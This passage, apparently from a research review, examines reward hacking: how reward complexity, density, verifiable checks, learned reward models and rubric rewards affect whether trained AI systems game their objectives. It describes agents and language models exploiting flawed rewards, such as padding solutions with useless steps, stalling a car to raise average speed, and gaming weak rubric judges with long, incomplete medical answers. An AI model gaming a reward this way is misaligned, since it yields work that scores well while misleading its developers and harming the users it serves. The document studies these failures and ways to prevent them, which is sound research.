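The last three rows are interactions, where the effect of one property depends on another. The interaction between alignment and complexity is the most relevant to the claim about simple rewards. It is negative and almost cancels the effect of complexity (0.094 − 0.089 = 0.005). The researchers don't state how they scaled the interactions, and on another common scaling about half of the complexity effect would remain. With either scaling, complexity did more harm when the reward was a poor match for the true objective. Density also seemed to help less when the reward was complex, but that result could easily be chance.

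Shihab and colleagues advise designers to "prioritize alignment with true objectives over simplicity", to use dense rewards where possible, and to check complex rewards carefully for loopholes. Their results support the first recommendation, since replacing a simple, poorly aligned reward with a complex, well-aligned one would still cut hacking by more than 20 percentage points.

### Doubts about the result

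The paper's main weakness is that it never defines complexity. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) republishes the experiment in the conference publication Findings of ACL, with the same numbers, and doesn't define the term either. Neither version describes the five environments. Density was a separate factor, so "complex" can't just mean that the reward came at many steps. It might mean that the reward had more terms, that the terms interacted, or something else, so a designer can't tell which kind of simplification would help.

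It's also hard to see how complexity could matter on its own. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives only a number, not the formula behind it. Suppose one reward for the cleaning robot measures the total area of clean floor in a building, and another adds up the clean area in each of its 20 rooms. The second has 20 terms, but both give the same number for everything the robot could do, so training would go the same way. Two rewards can produce different behaviour only if they score some behaviour differently, and then they may also differ in alignment. Because there were only two levels of alignment, the complex rewards in the "poorly aligned" group could have been worse aligned than the simple ones, which might explain why complexity did more harm in that group.

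Another problem is that the researchers seem to have counted hacks with automatic detectors, which had a precision of 77.1% in this experiment, so about 23 of every 100 cases they flagged weren't hacks. The detectors also missed about 17% of real hacks. These errors would matter little if they were equally common under simple and complex rewards, but an imbalance could produce the 9.4-point difference between them. Suppose the detectors flagged 40% of episodes on average, including false alarms in about 9% of episodes. If the false alarm rate was 4.5% of episodes under simple rewards and 13.9% under complex ones, false alarms would account for the whole difference.

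Such an imbalance is plausible because one detector looks for sudden changes in the reward, which may be more common when a reward has many parts. Akter and colleagues examined 50 false alarms from their expert-labelled episodes and traced 28% to noisy rewards and 18% to agents that were performing badly.

The detectors could also have exaggerated the benefit of dense rewards. One flags a weak correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over stretches of 50 steps, but a sparse reward may stay at zero for the whole stretch, which leaves no correlation to measure. An agent that learns little from a sparse reward may also perform badly enough to trigger a false alarm.

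The largest result is for alignment between the proxy and the true reward. It is also the least surprising, because there is less room for hacking when the two agree.

The reported statistics are a little odd too. The paper gives the effect of complexity as 0.67 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.003. An effect that large across 600 independent runs would have a far smaller p-value, and 0.003 is closer to what about 80 runs would give. Akter and colleagues may have adjusted for the runs sharing only five environments, but they don't explain the calculation. They also warn that the effects are unusually large because they designed the environments to maximise the contrast between conditions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that complexity increases hacking, and it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

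### Nine flawed rewards

In an older paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied how different kinds of mistakes in a reward lead to hacking. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules during the COVID pandemic, playing the shooting game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a person with diabetes. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and checked whether the true reward fell as the agents got larger.

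They also identified two kinds of flaw besides misweighting, which is using the right terms with the wrong weights. Ontological misspecification is using the wrong quantities to represent what designers want, such as average speed instead of commute time. Scope misspecification is measuring something over too small an area or too short a time.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
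|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalty for health costs too small | Misweighting | No | – |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
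| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Ontological | No | – |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies and four of the other five. This suggests that wrong weights may do less damage than wrong or missing measurements, although nine handpicked proxies aren't enough to establish it. A proxy marked "no" in the table may still be unsafe. When the researchers trained an agent for longer on the misweighted Riverraid proxy, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

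Pan and colleagues tested a proxy that simplified the true reward, although they didn't compare simple rewards with complicated ones. The true reward in their COVID task covered economic, health and political costs, and the proxy left out the political cost. This omission led to hacking by larger agents, which learned to impose restrictions early, before there were clear signs of an outbreak. This policy kept both infections and average restrictions low, but the researchers judged that it could cause public unrest.

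The diabetes case is more debatable. Larger agents reduced the patient's health risk, but the extra insulin they used cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. The researchers counted this as a failure because they considered a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. For a patient who cares mainly about health, the proxy might be close to the true reward.

In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent reached a certain size. In the clearest example, an agent controls a car waiting to merge onto a highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 25 metres per second, and merging would slow everyone to 23. If the car merges, the average speed is 23. If it stops on the ramp forever, the average is 20 × 25 / 21, or about 23.8. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car, which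 raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck on the ramp.

The small and large networks had the same reward, so an experiment that uses only one size of agent could easily miss a flaw in the reward. A comparison of a simple and a complicated reward might find no hacking under either because the agent was too weak to exploit them. Pan and colleagues also found hacking when the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, so a strong correlation doesn't guarantee safety.

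### Dense rewards with and without a limit

Other experiments compare dense and sparse rewards directly. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared a reward for passing every software test with one proportional to the number of tests passed. Hacking began slightly later with the proportional reward, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. By the end of training, the two rewards led to almost the same amount of hacking.

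The difference was much larger in a mathematics experiment. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) started with a sparse reward for a correct final answer and tried adding two kinds of learned score. The first, a single estimate at the end of whether the answer was right, made little difference to accuracy or solution length. The second scored every step of the solution and caused severe hacking. The language model wrote more and more steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually some steps contained only a single word or an emoji. In one example, a step consisting of the word "nothing" scored 0.13, and the total for the solution reached about 146.

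Both added scores came from neural networks, so the use of a learned reward doesn't explain the difference by itself. What mattered was that the model could collect more reward by adding steps. Gao and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this:

- Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scored 0.9 would earn nothing and a step that scored 0.13 would lose 0.67, so useless steps could never add to the total.
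- The other method, called Delta, rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. As in potential-based shaping, the scores in between cancel.

Both methods made training more stable in tests on several language models. The rewards were still dense and came from a learned network, but their total no longer grew without limit. This is good evidence that the hacking came from the way the step scores were added up, and that dense rewards were harmful only when summed that way.

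The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes another way to remove the incentive, which is to value a solution by its lowest future step reward instead of the sum. If a solution has two steps that score 0.9 and 0.8, adding a useless step that scores 0.13 raises the sum from 1.7 to 1.83 but lowers the minimum from 0.8 to 0.13. The survey reports that using the minimum substantially reduced hacking. It also argues that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they have "fewer degrees of freedom", but Shihab and colleagues found the opposite.

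Limiting the total may give a model a reason to skip useful steps if each extra step can only lower the score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, mentions reports of models that exploited reward models by writing extremely few steps, and of models that added unnecessary ones.

### Learning badly without hacking

Two experiments with robot arms also favour sparse rewards, but they are evidence about learning rather than reward hacking. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and move it to a target. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with a sparse reward for getting the object to the target, but learned none of them with rewards based on the object's distance from the target.

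The standard algorithm failed with the sparse reward too, unless it used a new training method. When the arm pushed the box to the wrong place, this method also stored the attempt as if that place had been the target, so the arm could learn from its failures.

Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the distance rewards discouraged the arm from experimenting. If the penalty at each step is the squared distance in metres, a box 20 centimetres from the target incurs a penalty of 0.04. A clumsy push that moves it to 30 centimetres raises the penalty to 0.09. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all. They also note that shaped rewards that do work for difficult tasks, such as the five-part reward for stacking bricks, are usually more complicated than the ones they tried, so a simpler shaped reward isn't necessarily better.

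*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares three rewards by training 30 agents on each, with the same algorithm and settings. The agents had to move the fingertip of a simulated arm to a target and keep it there. The dense reward penalised distance from the target and gave 1 point for each step inside the target. One sparse reward gave only the points for being inside the target. The other gave −1 at every step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped.

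Agents learned fastest with the dense reward, but those trained with −1 per step ended up reaching the target about three times as quickly on the easy version of the task and twice as quickly on the hard one. On the hard version, they also earned more of the dense reward than the agents trained to maximize it. This means that the agents with the dense reward had failed to find a policy that scored higher on it, rather than hacking it.

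The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because with the −1 reward, each episode also ended on arrival and the arm had to slow down. The dense reward and the other sparse reward both used fixed-length episodes. Vasan and colleagues found that, of those two, the sparse reward produced policies that were about as good or slightly better.

### Why the results on density disagree

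Shihab and colleagues found less hacking with dense rewards, but the circling bicycle and the racing boat are famous examples of agents hacking dense rewards. The finding and the examples could be consistent for several reasons.

The most important factor is probably whether the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. The agents in the bicycle and boat examples could, and so could the language model that wrote useless steps. A dense reward with a fixed total doesn't create an incentive to repeat rewarded actions. Shihab and colleagues don't describe their dense rewards in enough detail to tell which kind they used.

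The effect of extra rewards also depends on whether they are for results that designers want, such as clean rooms, or for methods, such as using bleach. The factorial experiment fits this explanation, since density helped more when the reward was well aligned.

Sparse rewards can look safe or dangerous when the agent hasn't learned the task. An agent that moves at random rarely finds a clever exploit, so a researcher who looks only for exploits will conclude that the sparse reward is safe. But a detector that counts poor performance as hacking may make the same reward look dangerous. An experiment should therefore report how well the agents did on the true task along with how often they hacked.

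Finally, the shaping cases are a collection of failures, so they show how a dense reward can go wrong but not how often.

### A cleaner test

The effect of reward density would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give one group of robots a point as soon as they clean each room, and give another group the same points all at once at the end. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, any given course of action earns the same total in both groups, so the best policy is also the same. Any difference in hacking must then come from how the timing of the reward affects learning. A separate comparison could change what the points are for, or whether the robot can earn them again by making a new mess.

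Testing the effect of the number of terms is harder, because the agent receives only the values the formula produces. If extra terms cause hacking, they do so largely because people make mistakes writing them, so the experiment has to include people. Researchers could give many designers the same task and the same list of outcomes to measure, then randomly assign half to write the shortest reward they can and half to add any terms they think would help. They would then train identical agents on all the rewards, including those that seemed to work well.

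Whichever property they test, researchers would need to keep several other things the same:

- The two groups of rewards should cover the same outcomes. Otherwise, the experiment would confuse simplicity with leaving things out.
- The environment, the agent's starting position and the rule for ending an episode should be identical, since each can change which behaviour earns the most reward.
- The algorithm and the amount of training should match, and the researchers should repeat the comparison with agents of several sizes in case hacking appears suddenly.
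- For language models, the difficulty of the tasks and the wording of the prompt should match. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that telling models to obey the rules reduced hacking without eliminating it. It also found that models with a memory of earlier games tended to keep hacking once they had started, so repeated games with the same memory shouldn't count as independent tests.
- The method of detecting hacks should work equally well for both groups. Ideally, researchers would calculate the true reward directly, or ask people to label the behaviour without telling them which reward the agent had trained on.

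They should also measure how much true reward each hack costs, as well as counting the hacks.

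## Learned reward models and fixed rules in language model training

Language model developers can score a model's answers with a neural network that has billions of parameters or with a short program that applies a fixed rule. For mathematics and code, many have chosen the rule, partly because models hacked the networks. Their choice may not be evidence for simpler rewards, because the rules could work better for other reasons, and larger networks have turned out to be harder to hack than smaller ones.

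### Two ways to score an answer

A reward model learns from comparisons. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people pick the better answer in each pair. The network then learns to give each answer a score R, on the assumption that only the difference between two scores affects which answer people prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of winning. A 1-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Training doesn't use people's reasons for their choices, so the network may learn to reward anything that winning answers tend to have in common, such as length.

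A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the model's answer with a known one or runs tests on its code, so it doesn't need the comparisons used to train a reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says the check gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets developers work out what they are training the model to do. It advises making a task verifiable wherever possible, but most open-ended requests for help can't be made verifiable.

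Even a simple check needs care. If the program accepted the right number anywhere in the response, a model could write out every whole number from 0 to 999 and be marked correct on any problem whose answer is among them. Developers therefore usually require the final answer in a particular place, such as a box. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also notes that an answer may have many equivalent forms, and that a fixed rule for judging proofs is hard to design.

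### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models that its researchers trained to reason. For the first, R1-Zero, the reward was

reward = accuracy + format

with equal weight on both terms. The accuracy term checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and the format term checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

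The researchers left neural reward models out of this training because they had observed that such models were "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". They also wanted to avoid the extra computation and complexity of retraining a reward model. The report gives no data on hacked reward models in reasoning tasks, so readers cannot check the observation from the report alone.

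DeepSeek documents one case of reward hacking in a supplement, but it involved a reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek trained that model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with an earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, choosing between them. When the researchers trained a policy on it, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. They attribute this to biases or errors in the reward model.

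That may be right, but the graph doesn't establish it. The helpfulness model was trained only on prompts that didn't involve reasoning, and it wasn't designed to measure programming skill. A policy optimized for a perfect measure of conversational helpfulness might also get worse at competitive programming. The decline could therefore come from what the reward model left out as well as from errors in what it measured.

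For the second model, R1, the researchers used reward models for general requests but limited them in several ways. They applied the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. The helpfulness score depended only on the final summary, not on the reasoning before it. The researchers also kept the preferred and rejected answers in the training pairs similar in length, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps on fixed rules, which suggests that the researchers trusted the learned reward much less.

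The researchers didn't keep R1-Zero's two-term reward for R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, because neither term discouraged this. For R1, they added a third term for the share of words in the intended language. When they tested this term on a smaller model, it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but made coding slightly worse. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that being able to check whether an answer is correct doesn't settle what else to reward, or by how much.

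The accuracy term also took a lot of work to build. The original tests for many of DeepSeek's programming problems weren't public, so the researchers had a language model write programs that generated new ones. They threw out tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that caught known incorrect solutions. The rule "passes all the tests" is short, but its quality depends on this work.

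### What developers did next

Technical reports from 2026 suggest that developers still favour checks for tasks with checkable answers, though these checks are less often fixed rules. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable rewards, or on rewards from a written list of criteria, as a standard stage of development. It reports training an NVIDIA model without the penalty for moving away from its starting point that developers often add as a precaution when using learned rewards.

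*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) recommends simple rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced reward models that output only a number with a generative reward model, a language model that is given written criteria and assesses an answer in words before scoring it. DeepSeek trains a single network to be both the policy and this reward model, and describes the resulting scores as highly robust. However, a network that judges its own answers may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

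*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes pass-or-fail rewards for mathematics, science and code, though a judge model can decide whether an answer passes. For general requests, Z.ai combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model. Its researchers consider rules precise but limited to what a rule can express. They find that reward models that output only a number give steadier scores than generative ones but are easier to hack.

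The developer StepFun reports in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) that, over 450 training steps on science and mathematics tasks, checking answers with a model led to results 2.0% better on average than checking them with a standard fixed program. This small difference favours the more complicated checker.

NVIDIA's reports also show how loosely developers now use the word "verifiable". *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) does most of its reinforcement learning in a stage with verifiable rewards and adds human preferences in a later stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), published two months later, includes chat and safety in a single stage of training on verifiable rewards. A fixed rule can check little of what makes a chat reply good, so some of these rewards presumably come from a model's judgement.

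| Report | Tasks with checkable answers | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Fixed rules and tests | Reward models, for the last 400 steps |
| *GLM-5* | Pass or fail, from judge models or other evaluation systems | Rules and two kinds of reward model |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Checkers for each task, some of them models | Generative reward model |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Verifiable rewards | Human preferences, in a later stage |
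| *DeepSeek-V4* | Fixed rules and tests | Generative reward model with written criteria |

Some developers also use fixed rules to stabilize a learned reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, combines a judge model's score with a fixed check in a nine-to-one ratio and describes the check as an "objective anchor" that reduces reward hacking.

These developers all publish their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may train their leading models differently.

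### Adding rules to a reward model

In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) tested whether rules could reduce hacking in ordinary conversation, where no program can check the answer. They showed a reasoning model 256 pairs of answers and asked it to explain why the preferred answer in each pair was better. The model then extracted general rules from its reasoning, such as avoiding redundancy or asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and merged the duplicates.

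During training, a smaller language model judged whether each answer followed each rule. Wang and Xiong took the share of rules that the answer followed, multiplied it by 10, subtracted 7.5 to put it on a similar scale to the reward model's score, and added the result to that score.

One experiment compared training on a reward model plus fixed rules with training on the reward model alone, for two passes through the data. Until step 52, another language model preferred the two policies' answers to the starting model's about equally often. After that, the policy trained on the reward model alone got worse, while the one with the added rules held steady. On a separate benchmark, the policy with rules finished about 5 percentage points ahead of the best alternative.

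The evidence is fairly weak. Wang and Xiong ran each method only once in this comparison and tested each checkpoint on 128 examples. At a win rate near 20%, as on the separate benchmark, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a 5-point gap at one checkpoint could easily be due to chance. The policy with rules did stay ahead throughout training, which is somewhat more convincing.

The rules may also have helped mainly by discouraging long answers. The judge could mark a rule as met only if the answer was concise. Another policy, trained on the reward model alone with settings chosen to control length, also avoided the decline on the first measure. When Wang and Xiong removed the scaling, the demand for conciseness or both, the win rate against GPT-4 on the separate benchmark fell from 21.6% to between 14.5% and 16.5%. The policies without rules scored between 15.1% and 16.8%.

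The experiment doesn't favour simpler rewards, because the policy that held up had the more complicated reward, which added a list of rules to the full reward model. The rules were also inexact. When Wang and Xiong had the judge mark the same answers 100 times with some randomness, it agreed with its own most common verdict about 83% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. They suggest that a judge can answer yes-or-no questions correctly more easily than it can give a precise score. That supports keeping each question simple, but not limiting the number of questions.

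### Larger reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models with more parameters are harder to hack.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive. The paper treated this model's scores as the true reward and used the model to label 100,000 comparisons. It used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then raised each proxy's score through reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

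They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model using the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). The table shows the effect of β using invented values, with α = 1.

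| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True reward, β = 0.25 | True reward, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With the larger β, choosing from more than about 150 answers makes the result worse, because the search increasingly finds answers that the proxy overrates. With the smaller β, the true reward is still rising at 60,000 answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

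In their experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so a larger reward model helped mainly by letting training go further before the true reward fell. Training the reward model on more comparisons also reduced overoptimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that reward models of different sizes resist overoptimisation equally well if they predict new comparisons equally well.

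The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same distance from the start. By contrast, in the simulated tasks that Pan and colleagues studied, larger agents sometimes hacked rewards that smaller ones didn't. Two sizes are too few to rule out a sudden change as policies grow.

The experiment's main weakness is that the stand-in for human judgement was a neural network of the same family as the proxies. A larger network may simply be better at imitating another network. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also acknowledge that their setup leaves out any difference between the comparisons people make and what they want. A larger reward model could copy the mistakes in those comparisons more closely.

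Still, larger models could plausibly help by relying less on simple features such as length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied on such features more. It tested methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, and the same formula fitted the results well. Wang and Xiong cite a related finding by Singhal and colleagues that training a model only to write longer answers can work about as well as training it on a learned reward. A network with many parameters can therefore apply a rule close to "longer is better", which is easy to hack because it is simple.

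### More comparisons and more models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a given number of comparisons can help. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of up to K, the average gain over the starting model is at most

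σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use everything in the comparisons. If K is large, the comparisons run out of information first, and moving further risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K roughly in line with log(pM).

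The returns from more data diminish quickly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the part of the limit that depends on data by only about 37%. Experiments over that range used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and the results closely fitted the predicted pattern for proxies of three sizes. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training new policies, and like the 2022 study they had no human judges. If the result holds more widely, developers can't expect to remove hacking just by collecting more of the same data. A fixed check avoids this limit on tasks where it is accurate, because it isn't learned from comparisons.

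Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds of retraining would raise the final true reward by βd log k. This gain is proportional to β, so it is largest for the reward models that are easiest to hack.

Another option is an ensemble, in which several reward models score the same answer. This is one way to combine rewards, as Amodei and colleagues proposed. Suppose five models give a padded answer scores of 9, 3, 2, 3 and 3. A policy trained on the first model alone would learn to pad its answers, but the average is 4 and the minimum is 2, so an ensemble using either would reward padding much less. If all five had learned from the same comparisons that long answers tend to win, they might all give the padded answer a 9, and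 neither the average nor the minimum would help.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models help reduce overoptimisation in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, first released in 2023. The same year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members can share the same errors. Aouad and colleagues still list ensembles among the methods that can limit the damage from reward hacking.

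Much of the later work has gone into making individual judges more capable. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models handled unfamiliar answers better than ordinary reward models did, which should reduce hacking. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), researchers trained a language model as a reward model and got better results when they trained it on answers from the policy it would be judging. Developers who use ensembles or generative judges are trying to reduce hacking by making the reward more complicated, since an ensemble has more parts than a single reward model and a generative judge does much more computation per answer.

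### Short, exact or easy to check

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says fixed rules are harder to hack because of their "simplicity and unbiased nature." Simplicity and lack of bias are separate explanations, since a rule could be simple but badly biased, like a reward for long answers, or complicated but accurate, like a large set of well-chosen tests.

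The length of a rule can't matter directly, because the policy receives only the score. A short rule may still be easier for people to get right or to fix, but DeepSeek's accuracy check took considerable work even though it can be described briefly.

Exactness is a better explanation, though the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. If a checker passes every correct answer and a random 10% of wrong ones, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0.1 on average, so the policy still does best by solving the problem. If the checker instead passes every answer that contains a certain phrase, the policy can earn full marks by learning the phrase. The second checker might make far fewer errors on ordinary answers but be much easier to hack.

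This could be why training can tolerate some inaccuracy, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues. Fixed checks for mathematics often make fairly harmless mistakes, such as rejecting 0.5 because the stored answer is 1/2. That wastes some good answers but doesn't let the policy earn points without solving the problem. A reward model can make the more dangerous mistake of giving bad answers high scores. Models can also find ways around fixed checks, so the difference is one of degree.

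Developers use fixed rules mainly for tasks with a known answer, and reward models for tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is. The vaguer tasks given to reward models may explain much of any remaining difference in hacking. DeepSeek's report doesn't separate the type of reward from the type of task, since the fixed rules scored reasoning and the reward model that policies hacked scored helpfulness.

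A fair comparison would use both kinds of reward on the same problems. Gao, Xu and colleagues came close in their mathematics experiment, which added learned scores to a fixed check of the final answer. Severe hacking appeared only when the policy could collect a separate score for every step, so adding a learned score to the fixed check was not enough to cause severe hacking on those problems. To find out whether the check prevented it, researchers would have to train on the learned score alone and use the known answers only to measure the result.

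## Rewards made of many criteria

Medical advice, creative writing and most other open-ended tasks have no fixed check for a good answer. For such tasks, many developers now write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a judge model mark each criterion as met or unmet. A formula combines the marks into a single number, the rubric reward. Each criterion is a plain sentence, but a rubric can have dozens of them, so rubrics are a good place to look for harm from having many terms in a reward.

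### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

The usual formula is a normalised weighted sum:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Some rubrics also list things to avoid, and an answer loses points if the judge finds them.

Suppose a rubric grades answers to a patient who describes chest pain. One critical criterion, telling the patient to call an ambulance, has a weight of 4. Six easy criteria, such as mentioning rest, have a weight of 1 each. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of 10. An answer that meets only the six easy criteria scores 0.6, while one that tells the patient to call an ambulance and meets one easy criterion scores 0.5. Training therefore favours the more dangerous answer. Researchers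 call this compensation, because points for easy criteria make up for the missing critical one.

Raising the critical criterion's weight above 6 would fix this example, since the easy criteria together could no longer outweigh it. With 29 easy criteria, the weight would have to be above 29, and each of the other criteria would then hardly affect the reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a policy can also learn easy criteria much faster than hard ones. Suppose the same amount of training could raise either the chance of recommending an ambulance by 10 percentage points or the chance of mentioning rest by 90. With the original weights, the first change would add 0.04 to the average reward and the second would add 0.09.

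The same paper tested this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test made almost no difference, because no criterion ruled it out.

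Training then had the effect these edits suggest. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on a medical benchmark's detailed criteria, the kind it had trained on. But its score for appropriateness, based on criteria that physicians had written and that training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

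### Mistaken judges and missing criteria

A policy can exploit a rubric because the judge applies it wrongly or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. Three more capable models then checked the judges' marks.

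With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the reward according to the three checkers levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had newly met according to its judge. In medicine, the share of these criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge.

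Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. In 36% of the cases, they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, they gave credit for something the answer didn't state or support, and in the remaining 29%, they accepted a related but different point.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubric by comparing the original medical model with the one trained in the run with the strong judge. The three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers without one. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

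The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% on being correct or avoiding something. The facts that a good answer should mention are much easier to list than all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble. The result fits the theory that agents neglect unmeasured qualities. However, Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and didn't train on rubrics with more weight on things to avoid, so they can't say how much of the decline this imbalance caused.

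### When one reward drowns out another

The same difficulty arises when developers add up a few separate rewards instead of many criteria. Much of this training uses a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If the reward is a sum, the part that varies most within the group influences the advantage most, even if other parts matter more.

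In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed computing a separate advantage for each reward and adding the advantages together. The table compares the two methods on four invented translations, each scored separately for accuracy and readability.

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.78 | 0.10 |
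| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.47 | 1.30 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.09 | −1.90 |
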